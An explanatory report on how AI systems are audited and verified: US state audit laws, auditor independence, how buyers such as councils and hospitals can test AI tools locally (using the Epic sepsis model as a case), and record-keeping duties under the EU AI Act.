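The Act forbids an audit if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and it forbids tying the auditor's fee to the result. These rules would stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a clean report. They don't limit how many years the same auditor may serve or when its staff may join the developer. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as one. The developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again.

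The access rules are stronger. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict notes and copies. The final report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
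- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed these;
- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor.

Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and security information but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency agency and its attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials best placed to question an audit may not see all the reasoning behind it.

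### California registers auditors without requiring audits

California enacted two related laws in September 2026. Neither obliges a developer to commission an audit.

SB 813 creates a status for auditors called "independent verification organization". According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which gives the law's text, the Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements and criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the auditee's control. The auditee may pay market rates but may not link payment to the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organisations for reasons such as misrepresented findings, poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses.

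Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. This suits a field whose methods change quickly, but two designated organisations could judge the same model by different tests. To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Earlier drafts of the law would have let a court presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated organisation had certified its model. Under the enacted text, an audit that followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This change is an improvement, because the presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, but the change also leaves developers with less reason to volunteer for audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment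 Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people, and the rejected drafts illustrate that danger.

The second law sets up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" audit, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law. This definition would exclude an audit that a company buys only to reassure customers. It would probably also exclude an audit under the Illinois Act, since the registry is organised around California's laws.

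An auditor can register without an examination by paying a fee and supplying contact details, any certifications, a short description of its services and a written procedure that names the standards it uses. The state must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The registry is mainly useful for enforcement. Anyone can report misconduct, the agency can remove an auditor, and an auditing firm may not punish employees who report misconduct. Auditors must follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which makes it clearer than the Illinois wording does that such standards may not exist.

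AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules of these measures. An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated. Anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the auditee in the past 12 months may not take part, and people working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while it is under way. Earlier drafts would also have banned such jobs for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, auditors can apply for jobs with the auditee as soon as the audit ends.

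Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules are exempt from these independence rules and from the list of required report contents. Their professional rules are demanding, so the exemption is not an obvious loophole. But complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which would have to judge whether an AI audit was technically sound.

| | White House accord | Illinois Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
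|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, by voluntary promise | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | No |
| Who may do it? | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | A third party with demonstrated competence | Designation is optional | Registered auditors only, for covered audits from 2029 |
| Pay linked to the result | No rule | Banned | Barred for designated organisations | No express ban, but compensation must be reasonable |
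| Auditing one's own work | No rule | No express rule | Part of the general test for conflicts | Banned |
| Moving between auditor and auditee | No rule | No rule | No express rule | Limits before and during the audit, none after |

Virginia has been more cautious. Its HB 797 orders a study, so developers there have no audit duty under it.

### Britain's plan for a profession

Britain has focused first on individual auditors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a group of experts and industry bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and guidance on the information they should receive. These would prepare for certifying or registering individual professionals. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications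 planned for 2026.

It chose to certify individuals first because it considered the methods and standards too immature for certifying audit procedures or accrediting firms. This reduces the risk of making poor procedures permanent. A certified individual could also refuse to sign a weak report, as a chartered accountant can, and would risk losing the qualification by signing it. But a voluntary scheme does not stop a company from hiring an uncertified auditor, and it does little about pressure on the audit firm, whose managers may care more about keeping the client than about one employee's code of ethics.

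### Grading independence

Most of these rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. A proposal from September 2026 would instead grade an auditor's independence by its ties to the developer, the technology they share and where its evidence comes from. An auditor can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, an outside firm may have no ties to a developer but rely entirely on the developer's own test results.

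Shared technology is the least familiar of the three, and rules on fees and employment don't address it. Auditors increasingly use language models to judge the answers of other language models. Suppose a developer's filter misses 10% of harmful answers, and the auditor checks what gets through with a different model that also misses 10%. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful answers get past both. But if the auditor uses the same model as the filter, it will tend to miss the same answers, and close to 10% could get through, even if the auditor has no financial connection to the developer.

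METR's unpaid work at Anthropic would get a high grade for party independence but lower grades for technology and evidence independence, because Anthropic supplied models and much of the data. A buyer or regulator would learn more from these three separate grades than from the word "independent". Someone other than the auditor would still need to assign them.

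## How can an organisation without AI specialists verify a system?

A hospital, council or small firm that buys an AI system can do much of the checking itself, because its staff know what a good result looks like in their own work. They can test the system on past cases and run it for a while without relying on it. They usually need outside help to attack the system, score large numbers of free-text answers or examine the model's internals. Local testing matters most, because a supplier's figures can be correct and still be a poor guide to how the system will perform elsewhere.

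### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, so hospitals try to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

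Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their hospital and published the results in 2021. The AUROC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

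The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two sets of figures differ. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and did not count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

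A nurse who treats sepsis could have raised this problem without knowing any machine learning, by asking how Epic decided which patients had sepsis and when it began, and whether an alert counts as a success if it arrives after the patient has started antibiotics. Checking Epic's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

Later studies confirmed the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It also reviewed Epic's other models. For one that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, the average was 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. For one that identifies patients who may need end-of-life care, it was 0.76, against Epic's 0.89. A buyer therefore can't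 take a fixed amount off every figure a supplier quotes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the first version at every site, but the results varied.

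| Health system | AUROC | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. So even a careful test at another hospital does not tell a buyer which alert score to use. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the improved second version, and more than 100 were still using the first.

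Many hospitals do not test their predictive models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of US hospitals used such models, according to a study of 2023 survey data. Of those hospitals, only 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. According to the University of Minnesota, hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to run these tests and more likely to buy off-the-shelf models, which may not suit their patients.

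### Turning claims into tests

Suppose a council wants to buy software that marks tenants' repair requests as urgent or routine. Staff will visit urgent cases within a day and routine ones within three weeks. The council should first write down what the software will decide and the worst thing that could follow from a mistake. A family with a gas leak or no heating could wait three weeks if the software marks their request as routine, whereas marking a dripping tap as urgent only wastes a visit. The council therefore needs to know how many urgent requests the software misses, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

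The supplier's claims will probably be too vague to test. The table shows how the council could rewrite four of them. The thresholds are examples, and the council should set its own before it sees any results.

| Supplier's claim | Statement the council can test |
|---|---|
| "Highly accurate" | The software marks as urgent at least 90% of the past requests that experienced staff consider urgent |
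| "Free of bias" | The share of urgent requests it misses is at most five percentage points higher for tenants who write in limited English |
| "Staff stay in control" | When the council plants 20 wrong markings in a practice exercise, staff correct at least 15 |
| "Saves time" | Staff spend fewer minutes on each request, including the time they take to correct mistakes |

The current process is a useful guide for setting the thresholds. If staff now miss one urgent request in 20, software that misses one in 10 would be worse, however much time it saved. The council should also ask tenants and repair staff which mistakes matter most to them, since the managers who buy the software may never see its errors.

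### Reading an audit report

The supplier may offer an audit report instead of a local test. Someone with no technical training can check the report's scope, criteria, date and exclusions, and which version of the system it covers.

Suppose an auditor reports favourably on version 4.1 of a piece of software after testing it in March 2025 on 2,000 requests from two housing associations. All the requests were in English, and the auditor left out any that included photographs. To pass, the software had to agree with the associations' original decisions at least 90% of the time.

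The council would be buying version 5.0, so the report covers a different product unless the supplier can show that the changes were minor. If 30% of the council's requests include photographs and 10% of the rest are in other languages, the test resembled only 63% of its requests (0.7 × 0.9). The criterion is also weak, because if the associations' staff often overlooked damp, software that copied them would miss it too and still pass.

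If the auditor concludes only that nothing came to light, the council has limited assurance. A management-system certificate contains no result for the software. The council can still use a report with these gaps, because they show what its own test needs to cover.

### Testing on past cases

The council could draw 400 requests at random from the past year, so that the sample includes winter. Two experienced members of staff then mark each request urgent or routine without seeing the original decision or the software's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. This takes more work than reusing the original decisions, but those may contain the mistakes the council wants to avoid. The supplier should not choose the cases or see the staff's answers, and it must not have used the cases to train the software.

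Suppose the software agrees with the staff on 340 of the 400 requests, or 85%. Another 400 requests would have given a slightly different figure. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.85 and n = 400, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is plausibly between 81.5% and 88.5%. If the supplier claimed 95%, the council has good evidence that the claim does not hold for its own requests.

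The 85% figure may still be worthless. Suppose 60 of the 400 requests were urgent. A program that marked every request routine would be right about the other 340 and also score 85%. The council therefore has to count urgent requests marked routine separately from routine requests marked urgent. If the software marked 15 of the 60 urgent requests as routine, it missed 25% of them. The margin of error on that 25% is about 11 percentage points, because it rests on only 60 cases.

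Small groups have the same problem. If 40 of the 400 requests came from tenants who write in limited English, and the software got 34 of them right, its accuracy for this group is also 85%, but the margin is about 11 points. That gives a range from 74% to 96%, while a method better suited to small samples gives about 71% to 93%. The software could be much less accurate for these tenants without the test revealing it. To reduce the margin to 3.5 points, the council would need 400 requests from this group. It could look for more of them in earlier years, but should report them separately, because adding them to the main sample would distort the overall figure.

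A small firm may have only 50 past cases, which is too few to show that a system is good but often enough to show that it is bad. If the system gets 30 of the 50 right, its accuracy is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so a claim of 95% accuracy is clearly wrong for that firm. The margin accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for cases that staff marked wrongly or changes in the firm's requests since last year.

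Language models need a different kind of scoring, because two good answers can use different words. Staff can break an answer into facts and check each one. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes a language model that summarises colonoscopy reports for Changi General Hospital in Singapore. The model extracts details such as the number and size of polyps and recommends follow-up in line with a medical guideline. A doctor can check the details against the original report and the recommendation against the guideline. Staff should also run some cases several times, since the answers can vary.

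### Running the system beside the existing process

Past cases cannot show everything that will happen in use. The council therefore next runs the software on new requests while staff decide them as before, without seeing its answers. It records the software's answers and the staff's decisions and compares them later.

This can reveal problems with timing and missing data. The second Epic model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it by the end of that hour. A test on complete past records could hide this gap because the blood count would already be in the file.

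Staff must not see the software's answers during the test, because they might act on them and change the result. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could lead a doctor to order these, making the patient more likely to count as a true case and the model look more accurate. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. A buyer can avoid this problem only by testing the system before anyone relies on it.

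The trial should last until it includes enough of the cases that matter most. If the council receives 100 requests a week and 15 are urgent, ten weeks will yield 150 urgent requests. Even if the software misses none of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%, by the 3/n rule. The council should decide in advance what result would make it stop, because a team that has spent ten weeks on a trial will be reluctant to give up.

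After the trial, the council can introduce the software gradually. For the first few months, staff might keep reading every request that the software marks routine, and then move to a random sample. If they checked only the requests marked urgent, they would not find the urgent ones that the software had wrongly marked routine.

### Contract terms

The council should settle its rights before it signs, because the supplier has little reason to grant them afterwards. It needs at least four:

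- **Audit rights.** The council, or a tester it chooses, may test the system and read its documentation. The council may also share the results with other public buyers.
- **Notice of changes.** The supplier must announce a new version in advance, including any change to a language model it buys from another company. The council may test the new version before it goes live.
- **Logs.** The council receives its own copy of each request, the software's answer, the version and any correction by staff, in a format it can read without the supplier's software.
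- **Exit.** The council may leave without a penalty if the system fails an agreed test. The supplier must hand over the council's data and keep the service running while the council changes to something else.

The 400 marked requests make the second of these rights easy to use. When a new version arrives, the council can run the same requests again and check only the answers that have changed. If 20 answers have improved and 20 have got worse, overall accuracy is the same, but staff may find that the new mistakes all concern heating. Staff will need to replace some of the requests each year, especially if the supplier has seen them.

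An exit clause is useful only if the council can still do the work without the software. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends procedures for bypassing or switching off a system, with a backup to keep the service going. It also includes a question about what the organisation will do if a third party's software fails. The council's backup might be a few staff who stay in practice by sorting some requests by hand every month.

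A small buyer may be unable to persuade a large supplier to accept such terms, but it can at least borrow wording from the model clauses for AI contracts that a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published in 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. If the supplier still refuses any test on the council's own cases, the council has no evidence that the software works for its tenants and should limit its use or buy something else.

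### When to hire a tester

| Step | What staff can do | When a hired tester helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the decision and the harm | All of it | Rarely |
| Rewriting claims as tests | Choose the errors and limits that matter | The claim concerns security or an unfamiliar measure |
| Reading an audit report | Check scope, criteria, version, date and exclusions | Someone must judge whether the method supports the conclusion |
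| Testing on past cases | Choose and mark the cases, count the mistakes | Groups are small, or the answers are free text |
| Running beside the existing process | Compare the software's answers with their own | Someone must connect the software to live data safely |
| Agreeing a contract | Decide what they need, with a lawyer | Someone must specify the logs and version records |
| Attacking the system | Report tricks that people already try | Outsiders can send it text, files or images |

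A vague request such as "check that our AI is safe" leaves the tester to decide what to look for. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) offers a better template, drawn from a Singaporean scheme that matches organisations with testers. Participants must record how the system is used, its technical design, the risks and the test for each risk. They must also record the methods and tools, the threshold between a good and a bad result, the difficulties they met and the effort each side put in.

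The council can complete the first and third of these itself and ask the tester to supply the rest. Its brief might state that version 5.0 will sort about 5,000 requests a year, that the main risk is a missed urgent request, and that the council will accept a miss rate of at most 10%. The council could ask the tester to check whether spelling mistakes, other languages or photographs raise that rate, and whether a tenant could get any request marked urgent by adding a certain phrase. The tester should also hand over the test cases and results, so that the council can repeat the tests on the next version or have someone else do so.

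The brief should require the tester to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it, because the supplier's software might, for example, cut off a tenant's message after 200 words.

### A method for assessing the whole project

A test of the software can miss faults in the project around it, such as a tool that nobody needs. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a method that covers both. They call it assurance rather than auditing because they want it to help organisations improve a system throughout its life, as well as to find faults afterwards. It has four parts:

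- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should be involved at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring in use;
- interview questions for six groups, namely leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects;
- a maturity rubric, which rates each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading;
- a template for the final report.

The assessor first finds the people who fill each role, then interviews them and collects the data, code, models and documents. The rubric rates how well the team worked separately from what it produced. For example, a team might carefully study how staff do a task and still build a tool that disrupts their work. The assessor then combines the ratings into one of four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor had too little access to judge, and the other three mean the system falls short of baseline expectations,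 meets only the baseline, or meets best practice. The separate grade for inadequate access helps a buyer because it prevents a supplier from withholding evidence and still getting a vaguely positive report.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four people. The company had already abandoned the tool, which managers had pushed for because they wanted to be seen using AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One of its intended users on the staff wanted to know how it affected people later but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and in both projects staff changes had left gaps in what people knew. The researchers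 also report that intended users were not properly consulted in one of the two projects, and that a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

Six experts who reviewed the method considered it comprehensive and easy for a professional to learn. Some warned that different assessors might reach different ratings, and one found it too general. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment.

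These trials are weak evidence that the method works. The researchers applied it themselves. They did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents, so they tested the interviews much more fully than the ratings of results. They interviewed nobody affected by either system. They also intend the method for trained assessors, and some interviewees found the questions hard to follow. A council could still borrow the simpler questions, such as who asked for the tool and whether its intended users want it.

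### Shared help

The UK toolkit appeared in September 2026 and is mainly for government departments. It contains guidance, a long list of questions, a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. For example, a risk with a 20–50% chance of occurring and a potential loss of £200,000 to £1 million scores 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact, which gives 12.

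The toolkit's questions are probably more useful to a small buyer than its scores. A catastrophe that is unlikely to happen scores 5 (1 × 5), and so does a trivial fault that is almost certain (5 × 1), although a sensible council would treat them differently. A loss of £50,000 counts as minor or moderate on the scale, but it could ruin a small firm. The toolkit is designed for a team that includes data scientists, security staff and lawyers, though one person may fill several roles. It is too new for there to be good evidence on whether it improves decisions.

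An organisation that does not know which of its products contain AI can start with the UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool*. Its first question is whether the organisation keeps a complete record of the AI systems it develops and uses.

Singapore goes further by helping organisations find a tester. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, began a pilot in February 2025 that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check the content of public-facing tools. Most used test cases specific to their application, and nobody had the right ones ready at the start. Human reviewers and other language models scored most of the answers. Participants warned that models used as judges need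 careful design and regular comparison with human judgement.

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025. Tests last up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors. This appears to include the pilot's 17, since AI Verify Foundation (2026) presented 13 new cases. In one of the new cases, Changi General Hospital and the firm Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

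These figures show that hospitals and companies will use such a service, but not that it made their systems better. Participants publish how they tested and keep the results confidential. The scheme also excludes many ordinary buyers. The application being tested must normally use a language model or a similar model, and the test must teach the foundation something new, so the council's repair software might not qualify. The foundation's help is free, but the tester may charge a fee, and public funding for that fee is limited. Participants do not receive a certificate.

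Buyers can also share documents and test cases. The GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in 2023, gives public agencies template contract terms and a standard fact sheet for suppliers to complete. This saves each agency from writing its own, although a completed fact sheet still contains only the supplier's claims. Pooling test cases would let buyers measure a system's performance more precisely than each could alone. If ten similar councils each contributed 40 requests from tenants who write in limited English, they would have 400, and the margin of error for this group would fall from about 11 percentage points to about 3.5.

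In 2024, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test medical AI for many hospitals at once. Such a laboratory might have found the weakness of the first Epic model before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. But it could not have told each hospital which alert score to use for the second version, because the right score ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. A shared laboratory could therefore reject bad products and give small hospitals a better starting point, but each hospital would still need to run a local test. The proposal did not include a trial, so it is not evidence that such laboratories work.

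### Can the buyer judge the auditor?

A sceptic could reply that hiring a tester does not solve the problem, because a council that cannot tell whether software is good may be equally unable to tell whether a test of it is good. A confidently written report full of unfamiliar statistics could then mislead the council more than the supplier's brochure did.

Judging a tester takes some expertise, but less than doing the tester's job. The council can pick 20 of the tester's cases and ask experienced staff whether the scoring is right. It can ask the tester to explain each serious failure using a real tenant's request. It can also check whether the tester finds faults that the council already knows about but has not mentioned. Suppose there are five such faults. A tester with an even chance of finding each one would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so a tester who finds none is probably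 not very good. This check covers only known faults, and a tester who finds all five may still miss others.

Outside checks on the tester help too. Singapore announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms in May 2026, which could at least spare buyers from judging a firm's technical skills on their own. Buyers can examine independence more easily. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence separately for the auditor's ties, shared technology and evidence, and gives the whole audit the lowest of the three grades. The council can ask about all three in plain language. Even if the council paid the tester's fee, that does not make up for relying on logs that the supplier could have edited.

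Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that the UK toolkit recommends testers who are independent of the project team but doesn't say how independent they should be. A colleague from another team in the same organisation could therefore qualify.

A council cannot judge whether a tester searched well for hidden weaknesses in a large language model, and its staff's knowledge of repairs won't help. For questions like this, it has to depend on accreditation, a second tester or a regulator, or avoid uses where such a weakness could do serious harm. For instance, the software could suggest a priority, while any message that mentions gas, fire or flooding goes straight to a person.

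## Which records must be kept, and for how long?

EU law will require the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years. Whoever controls the system's logs will have to keep them for at least six months. Neither period depends on how long the system stays in use, so an organisation that keeps only the legal minimum may end up running a system that nobody can properly audit. The articles that set these periods also omit some records an auditor needs, such as complaints.

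### What each record is for

Suppose a council buys a system that recommends whether to grant housing benefit, a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. An auditor would want nine kinds of record.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and risk decisions | Is the council using the system for what it was built to do, and who accepted the known risks? | Both |
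| Data origin | Where did the training data come from, and whom do they leave out? | Provider |
| Training and test results | Which tests did the system pass and fail before release? | Provider |
| Versions | Which model made this recommendation? | Both |
| Logs | What did the system receive and recommend on a given day? | Whoever runs the system |
| Human overrides | Do staff correct the system or approve everything? | Council |
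| Complaints | Which mistakes did applicants notice that the tests missed? | Council |
| Incidents | When did someone learn of a serious fault, and what did they do? | Both |
| Earlier audit reports | Did anyone fix what the last auditor found? | Whoever commissioned the audit |

Many of these records are hard to interpret on their own. If staff overrode only 2 of 5,000 recommendations, the system may be excellent, or staff may be approving whatever it recommends. The second explanation is much more likely if 150 of the refused applicants later appealed successfully, so an auditor needs records of appeals as well as overrides to judge between the two.

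Missing records about a data set are especially hard to replace, because only the people who built the data set know what they did to it. According to Verma and colleagues, poor documentation prevents auditors from checking data sets rigorously and can hide irregularities in how developers processed them. The problem is worse when the developer bought the data from another company.

### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

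Researchers designed standard forms for some of these records before lawmakers required any. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a data set's purpose, contents and method of collection. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, introduced model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, test conditions and limitations. Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, later made model cards its standard documentation. A newer format, the AI bill of materials, is a machine-readable list of a model's data sets, licence and other components.

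Most popular models now have a model card, but the cards often leave out what an auditor would need. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of all models on Hugging Face had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields on safety. The more popular models in this group were not documented more thoroughly.

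Chae and colleagues object that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, and describe no tests. Developers also often train models on the output of other models, but the cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that builds on such a model cannot tell whether its tendency to refuse certain requests comes from the developer or from an earlier model.

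*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examines bills of materials that a program generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. This overstates completeness, because every generated file received 20 points for basic fields such as a serial number. The average was only 19.5% on the part of the score that covers data sets, limitations, ethical considerations and similar matters. A data set was named for about 39% of the models, and a licence for 73%.

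The program checks whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is true, and it may miss information that a developer put in an unusual place. But people who read the cards have also found gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and test metrics, while only about 60% described unsuitable uses.

Regulated products have similar gaps in their public documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported demographic data on study patients for 95.5% of devices, and no reported assessment of bias for 91.3%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a record 168 AI devices in 2024. Only 15.5% of their public summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

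All of this evidence comes from published documents. A manufacturer may have given the FDA much more than the public summary contains, and an auditor with access to the full file could see it. But for a model that anyone can download, the model card may be the only documentation outsiders ever get.

### The technical file

The AI Act's technical documentation asks for much more than a model card. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows the current wording. Under Article 11, the provider must write the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

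- the system's purpose, its version and how this version relates to earlier ones;
- how the provider built the system, with the reasons for its main design choices and trade-offs;
- where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the tests, with dated and signed reports;
- the expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people, and why the chosen measures suit the system;
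- the risk management system, the changes made during the system's life and the plan for monitoring it in use.

The dates and signatures help an auditor work out who knew what, and when. If the provider signed a report on disabled applicants three months after release, that report cannot have informed the decision to release. The reasons are useful too. The law sets no measure of fairness or robustness, but an auditor without an agreed criterion can at least examine why the provider chose its own.

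The file also has gaps. Annex IV requires a description of the training data but does not list the data themselves or a working copy of the model. It requires the monitoring plan but does not expressly require the results. It also omits records of complaints and staff overrides, which the deployer usually holds anyway.

Some providers will also struggle to complete the file. Suppose the housing benefit system contains a small text classifier that its provider downloaded for free. Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it used this component. Component suppliers normally have to agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, but the Act exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the classifier's model card does not name its training data, the provider may have no way to find out what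 data was used.

The 2026 amendments may make some files less detailed. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit a simplified version, and the European Union extended this option to somewhat larger companies. The Commission still has to write the simplified form, which notified bodies will have to accept. It will save small firms a lot of work but could leave a later auditor with less to examine.

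### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and check how it operates in use.

The Act lists the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for benefits, hiring or credit. The provider of the housing benefit system could log faults and software updates, leave out what each applicant entered, and argue that it had recorded the relevant events. An auditor could not then reconstruct a refusal, even if the council kept every log. One of the European standards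 still in development covers logging and may settle this.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control. If the provider runs the housing benefit system on its own computers, it will probably hold most of the logs, and the council may hold none unless its contract gives it a copy.

These duties apply to high-risk systems, including those built on general-purpose models. The requirement to keep such logs does not extend to a general-purpose model merely because it is very capable.

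### The periods compared

The 2026 amendments did not change the AI Act's retention periods, which the table sets beside those in two other laws.

| Record | Holder | Starting event | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, quality management documents, notified body decisions and declaration of conformity (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider | System goes on the market or into service | 10 years |
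| Technical file, declaration and any certificate (Article 22) | EU representative of a non-EU provider | The same | 10 years |
| Instructions, declaration and any certificate (Article 23) | Importer | The same | 10 years |
| Logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Not stated, presumably when the system creates the log | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, normally at least 6 months |
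| Technical file and logs of a financial institution | The institution | Set by financial services law | Set by financial services law |
| Technical file of a medical device (EU Medical Device Regulation) | Manufacturer | Last device of the type goes on the market | At least 10 years, or 15 for implants |
| Unredacted audit report (Illinois) | Large frontier developer | End of the model's deployment | 5 years |
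| Information redacted from published documents (Illinois) | Frontier developer | Not stated, presumably publication | 5 years |

The AI Act requires financial institutions to keep the technical documentation and logs as part of their records under financial services law, so banks have to check that law for the retention periods. A bank that deletes its loan model's logs after the six months mentioned in the AI Act could be breaking financial services law.

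The retention period may start later under medical device law than under the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, counts the period from the sale of the last device of a type. The AI Act does not specify whether each sale of the same system starts a new ten-year period. For a diagnostic program sold from 2029 to 2036, the AI Act's period would end in 2039 if it runs from the first sale, while the period under device law would last until 2046. Because the AI Act requires a single technical file for a product that both laws cover, the manufacturer would in practice have to keep that file until 2046.

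Illinois's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to have a yearly audit and to keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Here "a frontier model" presumably refers to the models that the audit covered. Otherwise, a company that always has some frontier model deployed would have to keep every report indefinitely.

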